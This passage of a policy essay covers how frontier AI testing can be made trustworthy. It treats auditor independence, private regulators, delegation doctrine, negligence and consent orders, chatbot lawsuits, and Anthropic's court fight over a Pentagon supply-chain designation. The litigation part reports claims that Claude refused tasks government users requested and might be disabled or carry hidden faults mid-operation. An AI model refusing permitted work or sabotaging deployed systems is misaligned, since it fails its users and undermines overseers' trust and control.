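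Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over a limit. The same audit firms often worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. Plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

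The trial tested several changes together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. It suggests that the safeguard in the Illinois and California laws, a ban on fees that depend on the result, is too weak. A Gujarati plant didn't need to tie its auditor's fee to the result, because it could hire someone else the following year. A large developer in Illinois will be able to do the same. California's November recommendations are closer to the trial's design, since the state might assign auditors itself.

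Part of the Gujarat design would be hard to copy. Repeat checks are less reliable for AI models than for chimneys, where a second engineer can insert a probe and get a comparable number. Two honest teams can test the same model and disagree, and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed even within a single team. Repeat checks would work better for compliance, because a second auditor can read the same minutes and logs. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors with no ties to the company, and frontier AI has very few. The Gujarat plants also cut their pollution under a regulator that could close them, whereas the maximum penalty in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation.

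METR avoids the problem of fees by relying on donations. But METR's *Featured Research* discloses that AI companies have supplied access and tokens, meaning free use of their models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. A developer that disliked a report could provide less of both. A legal right to see the evidence would fix this, but central payment wouldn't, because the evaluator depends on access rather than money. The Illinois law is stronger on access to evidence than any private agreement.

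Credit ratings show a pattern similar to the Gujarat result. Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found in 2012 that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did during those years, and that Standard & Poor's ratings rose to match once it charged issuers too. The higher ratings were not necessarily wrong, but their timing is hard to explain without the change in who paid.

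### Private regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that private bodies write the rules as well as audit compliance. Under the proposal, set out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and a later version in 2023, government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each regulator would write its own detailed rules and develop its own tests. Every AI company would have to hire a regulator but could choose which one. Government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients failed to meet the required outcomes.

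Hadfield and Clark argue for private regulators mostly on the grounds of speed and skill. A private regulator could pay salaries that a government agency can't, and would earn more by inventing a test that caught dangers at lower cost. They also point to legal services in England and Wales, where a public board oversees several professional regulators.

One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Something similar happens with car emissions tests in New York State, where the garages that do the testing compete for drivers. In a 2013 study of about 28 million tests, Victor Bennett and colleagues found that garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. Garages know that a driver who fails can go elsewhere next year.

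Hadfield and Clark expected this problem and argue that a lax regulator would miss the government's targets and lose its licence. That could work for self-driving cars, which crash often enough for officials to compare crash rates among different regulators' clients. It works badly for catastrophic misuse, because a lax regulator and a strict one might both go ten years without a disaster. Officials would then have to judge the regulators by their methods, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was meant to let them do without.

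The market would also be tiny. If five large developers shared three regulators, most regulators would have only one or two clients and would be reluctant to anger them. Government could assign clients at random, as in Gujarat, and have regulators compete for licences instead. That would remove the incentive to be lenient, but also most of the pressure from customers to be quick and cheap. I think this would be a good trade for biological and cyber risks, where leniency does far more harm than an expensive test.

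California's bill moved away from this proposal as it went through the Legislature. The 2025 version resembled a regulatory market, except that it offered certified developers immunity from lawsuits instead of legally requiring them to buy certification. That immunity would have made a lenient certifier very valuable to a developer. The final law still lets private bodies propose their own tests, but a company gains only some evidence it can use in court.

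### How much public power can a private body hold?

The Constitution also limits the power Congress can give to private parties. Under a 1935 law, the producers of more than two-thirds of the coal in a district could agree on minimum wages with a majority of its miners, and the agreement bound every other producer there. A similar rule covered working hours. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of their competitors. Four years later, the Court accepted a revised law in which producers only proposed coal prices and a public commission could change them.

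The Court returned to the subject in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service in rural areas, schools and hospitals. A private non-profit forecasts how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the forecast to set the charge. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the non-profit only gave advice, since the FCC appoints its board, can revise its figures and makes the decision. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who agreed with the result, doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation, so the doctrine may weaken.

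On this reasoning, private auditors who report facts are fairly safe. An Illinois auditor can find that a developer broke its framework, but only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, and a court would impose it. The licensed assessors in the federal FRONTIER Act should also be safe, as long as an official decides how to act on their findings. METR's arrangement with Anthropic involves no public power.

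A federal regulatory market is more exposed to legal challenge, because private regulators would write rules that companies had to obey. Horse racing is a close precedent. In 2022 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi struck down a law that let a private authority write the sport's safety rules, because the FTC could only check that the rules were consistent with the statute. Congress then let the FTC change the rules. The same court accepted that change in 2024 but still objected to the authority's power to investigate and punish, while two other appeals courts upheld that power. The Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider in light of the FCC decision. A board of leading developers that set binding thresholds for newcomers would be even riskier, because it would closely resemble the coal producers.

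The federal rule about Congress's powers doesn't bind state legislatures, but due process does, and many state constitutions set their own limits. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down the powers of a growers' foundation that taxed cotton farmers to pay for killing boll weevils. California's 2025 proposal might have faced a similar legal problem, because a private certificate would have taken away an injured person's right to sue.

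Congress could protect a private standard-setter by letting an agency revise or reject its rules, but waiting for the agency would lose much of the speed that makes private bodies attractive. The telephone fund partly solves this by treating the non-profit's forecasts as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days after publishing them. The Court upheld the scheme with that feature. New biological tests could similarly take effect two weeks after a licensed body proposed them, unless the agency objected. Courts might be stricter about a binding safety rule than about a budget forecast, and an agency without virologists would not know when to object.

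## What can courts require of developers and of governments?

A court can make a developer pay for skipping a test, which a private auditor can only report. Courts can bind both companies and officials once someone with a legal claim has sued. People harmed by a model can sue its developer, and a developer can sue a government that has restricted its products.

### Negligence and industry custom

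Someone who sues for negligence must show that the developer owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care and so caused their injury. No statute has to specify which tests a developer should run, because a judge or jury decides after the harm what a reasonable developer would have done before the release. Other developers can then use the decision as a guide.

A developer can't always defend itself by pointing out that its competitors skipped the same test. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the T.J. Hooper, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter. These two had no working receivers, which was common at the time. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts ultimately decide what care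 requires.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force. If courts ask what is reasonable instead of what is usual, a plaintiff can cite the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, even though no general law requires developers to follow it. That seems right, but the device in Hand's case was cheap and plainly worked. Tests for biological misuse cost more, and experts disagree about what they measure, so a developer could find a respectable witness to defend skipping a test.

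### The cost of a skipped evaluation

Hand put his reasoning into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. A defendant is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so P is more accurately the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm. With that change, the formula has the same form as the inequality based on Eldridge's case. Juries rarely see the formula and are usually told to consider what a reasonably careful company would have done.

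In a hypothetical case, a developer skips an outside evaluation of its safeguards against hacking. The evaluation would have cost $500,000 and delayed the launch by four days, at $2 million a day, so B is $8.5 million. There is a 2% chance that the safeguards have a flaw that will let criminals shut down a hospital network and cause a loss of $2 billion.

| Share of such flaws the evaluation would catch | Reduction in the probability of harm | Reduction in expected loss | Negligent to skip it? |
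|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 percentage points | $24 million | Yes |
| 40% | 0.8 percentage points | $16 million | Yes |
| 20% | 0.4 percentage points | $8 million | No |

The hospitals could still lose in the middle row. American courts generally ask whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury, and an evaluation that catches 40% of flaws would probably have missed this one. The developer would then owe nothing despite its carelessness, unless the hospitals' lawyers could show that this particular flaw was easy to find. Some states relax the rule for patients whose doctors reduced their chance of recovery, but courts have mostly limited that exception to medical malpractice cases.

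### What compliance proves

In many US states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence in itself if the legislature meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. In California, a violation creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut. A plaintiff could try this argument with SB 53, but only the Attorney General can seek the Act's penalties, and a developer would argue that lawmakers did not want private claims to rest on the Act.

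Courts usually treat a safety statute as a minimum, so violating one hurts a defendant's case more than complying helps it. Under laws like SB 53, which leave the choice of tests to the company, a developer could follow a weak framework perfectly and still lose a negligence case.

Similarly, a plaintiff can usually tell the jury that a company broke its own framework, but the framework doesn't set the legal standard. Judges worry that if it did, companies would write down as little as possible. The T.J. Hooper reasoning weakens the incentive to promise little, because a court can find that a developer should have run an outside evaluation it never promised.

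European law is moving towards making claims easier. The European Commission abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note, but a separate directive on defective products counts software as a product. Member states had to put this directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a company withholds relevant evidence or has broken mandatory safety rules, a court must presume that its product was defective until the company shows otherwise. This gives developers a reason to keep good test records, but only individuals can claim under the directive, for losses such as injury and damaged property.

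### Procedure by court order

A court can use an injunction to specify what a developer must change, while a damages award leaves the developer to work that out. To get a permanent injunction from a federal court, a plaintiff generally has to show an irreparable injury that money can't remedy, and that the order would be fair to both sides and consistent with the public interest. Someone who only fears an upcoming release would probably fail because they haven't been harmed yet. Orders about testing are therefore more likely to come from cases brought by government enforcers, such as the one California's Attorney General brought against OpenAI in November.

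Judges also have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court set aside an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain a reasonable data-security programme, because the judges thought nobody could tell what would breach it. An order to "test models adequately" would have the same defect, and a judge would need to know a lot about evaluations to write a more specific one.

A consent order avoids some of this difficulty, because the company negotiates the terms with the enforcer before a judge approves them. A well-known example in technology is the FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook, which a federal court approved in April 2020. Facebook had to pay $5 billion and run a privacy programme for 20 years. Before it launches or changes a product, it must review the privacy risks and record its decisions. An outside assessor, whom the FTC can reject or remove, examines the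 programme every two years and may not rely mainly on what managers say. A committee of independent directors oversees the programme. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and the company's compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the programme meets the order's requirements, and they risk personal penalties if they lie.

This would be a fairly complete procedure for release decisions if it covered biological risk instead of privacy. It would include the dated memo, an auditor the developer could not freely choose, and a named person accountable for the result.

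Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement. Rohit Chopra objected that it did not change Facebook's business model and gave its executives legal protection for past conduct. Facebook could still decide how much privacy risk was acceptable, as long as it documented the decision. Judge Timothy Kelly found the alleged violations shocking, but he approved the order because courts owe the government considerable deference when it settles a case.

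Later events give some support to both sides. Under Facebook's previous order, the accounting firm PwC had found the company's privacy controls effective for a two-year period in which Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained its users' data. The new assessor was harder to satisfy. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the 2020 order as well, and that the assessor had found serious gaps in the privacy programme. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, disputed this. If the FTC was right, the 2020 order was better at finding problems, through its stricter audit, than at making the company fix them.

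### The AI cases so far

Recent lawsuits over chatbots have begun to deal with testing. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let a mother's negligence and product-liability claims against Character Technologies go ahead. The mother's 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with the company's chatbots. Conway held that the company owed a duty of care because releasing its app to the public had created a foreseeable risk. The company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided which tests a careful company would have run.

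The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, make a claim that bears more directly on a release decision. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week so that it could launch the model before a Google event. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. If a court reached this claim, it would have to decide how much testing was enough, using the company's schedule and messages as evidence.

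Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he stood accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Walters had offered no evidence of the procedures a reasonable company would have used. She also declined to treat releasing a system known to make mistakes as negligent in itself. This was one trial court's ruling on a defamation claim, but published testing standards could supply the kind of evidence Walters lacked.

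All three cases are far from catastrophic risk. Each concerns harm to one person and has a record of what the chatbot wrote. If someone used a model to help make a weapon, the developer could blame the attacker and argue that the same instructions were available elsewhere. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that intruders cause if the plant's security was inadequate, and they want AI companies to remain similarly responsible for misuse. Ordinary negligence law can also hold developers liable for foreseeable misuse, but the plaintiff would still have to prove how much the model contributed.

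### Harm larger than the company

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability, enforced through lawsuits, works well where companies understand their risks better than officials do. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes looks for the cheapest way to prevent it, so nobody has to tell it which precaution to take. This argument fits frontier AI, where developers know most about which tests still work.

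Shavell also identified conditions under which liability fails, and frontier AI meets those too. A company can't pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $200 billion could cause a $1 trillion disaster, its shareholders can lose at most a fifth of the damage, so even a perfectly calculating developer will spend too little on prevention. Victims may also never sue, because they can't trace an attack to a model or because the harm is spread thinly over millions of people.

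One response comes from nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor operators carry insurance and capped their liability. The industry's combined fund is now about $16 billion. Kierans and colleagues observe that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but doesn't make an accident any smaller. They like the idea of offering AI developers a cap in return for certified safety practices. This would be risky unless the certification is demanding, because a cap reduces the incentive to be careful.

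The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become disasters, so that developers pay for the risk they took as well as the harm they did. This would let courts act before a catastrophe. But the Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, and that limit is too low to account for a small chance of an enormous loss.

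Lawsuits are therefore most useful where harm is moderate and traceable. They also let plaintiffs obtain test logs that a developer would never publish. Neither advantage helps much with the first release of a model that could assist in a biological attack.

### The blacklisting of Anthropic

When a developer sues the government, a court examines how officials behaved. The fullest example so far is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which concerned government contracts and not the release of a model. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic refused two of them, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree.

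On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced on social media that the company was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. An official completed the four-page risk memo on the next business day. Hegseth signed the formal designation the following day, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March.

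He used two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 covers sensitive military systems and, according to Lawfare, operates entirely within the Pentagon. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) normally gives a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, and any challenge goes to the D.C. Circuit. The only earlier order reported under either law was against a Swiss cybersecurity firm.

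On 9 March Anthropic sued in California and Washington. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company claimed that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it due process, skipped required procedures and exceeded its statutory powers.

### The ruling in California

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. Applying the three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, she found that the government had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. Before acting, officials had to notify the company, disclose the unclassified material they relied on, and let it answer at least in writing, unless the matter was urgent. Section 3252 does not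 provide for such notice. Lin based the duty on the Constitution, one of the exceptions that *Vermont Yankee* left open.

The case shows why notice is useful. In its memo, the Pentagon warned mainly that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before deployment. The government dropped the claim during the lawsuit and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden faults. Exchanging letters for a week in February might have resolved the original concern.

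Lin also held the Pentagon to the procedures in the statute and in the Pentagon's own regulations. Hegseth had to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and to tell Congress which alternatives he had considered. He stated the conclusion, but the record contained no discussion of any alternative. A regulation required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the Pentagon relied on one from Emil Michael, another under secretary, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. As in Accardi's case, officials had to follow their own regulation.

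The government argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision. Lin replied that better information might have changed his mind. She found that the stated reasons were a pretext, partly because they kept changing and partly because Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech. She ruled that the designation should be set aside and that agencies should be barred from carrying out the orders. The Pentagon remained free to buy from another supplier.

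### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under FASCSA on 25 September, by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view. Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude that stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, so in his view the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude would not respond when needed. Katsas rejected the speech claim because he concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

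The majority thought the Pentagon had followed sufficient procedure by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then letting the company contest it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, not with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

The two courts applied different statutes, so both rulings can stand, but the courts treated some of the same facts very differently. In the California record, the refusals came from a commercial version of Claude at a health agency, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the D.C. Circuit counted such refusals against the company even though Anthropic later resolved them. The court also relied on Anthropic's ability to supply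 updated versions of Claude.

The two courts differ most on whether officials could act before explaining why. FASCSA allows a shortened procedure when national security is urgently at stake. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it called the question of what counts as urgent "novel and difficult", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It nevertheless gave more weight to the danger of judges managing military AI purchases during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses. Lin saw no urgency, since the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and the Pentagon controlled when it would deploy a new one.

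Judges have good reason to defer to a military department's final decision about which software to trust in wartime, but less reason to excuse officials from hearing the company first when those officials had allowed up to six months to phase the product out.

The D.C. ruling still has practical force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the FASCSA order as binding despite the California injunction. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing among other things that Hegseth had skipped notice that Congress required. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive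 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not yet decided when he wrote on 20 November.

### Could a developer use these rulings against an order to stop a release?

The same constitutional claim could apply to an order that blocks a model. Congress exempted export controls from most of the APA, but it can't exempt officials from due process. After the June letter about Fable 5, Anthropic could have asked for the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply in writing. Under Lin's reasoning, the government would have had to show why it couldn't wait, and a jailbreak of a model already in public use is a better reason than a contract dispute. Under the D.C. majority's reasoning, a prompt explanation afterwards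 might have been enough. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the concern, so Commerce probably didn't meet even that standard.

A developer that wins on procedure alone may not get the restriction on its product lifted. In her order, Lin discusses three cases in which the D.C. Circuit found that the government had used a faulty process to label an organisation a security threat, including one decided in August about Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker. Each time, the court left the label in place while officials repeated the process. Lin went further because she had also found that the designation in her case violated the statute's substantive limits.

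How quickly a court provides relief depends heavily on whether a judge suspends the order at the start. Lin did so within three weeks of the filing. The D.C. Circuit refused, and its decision came 200 days after Anthropic sued. That is about four times as long as a leading model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index.
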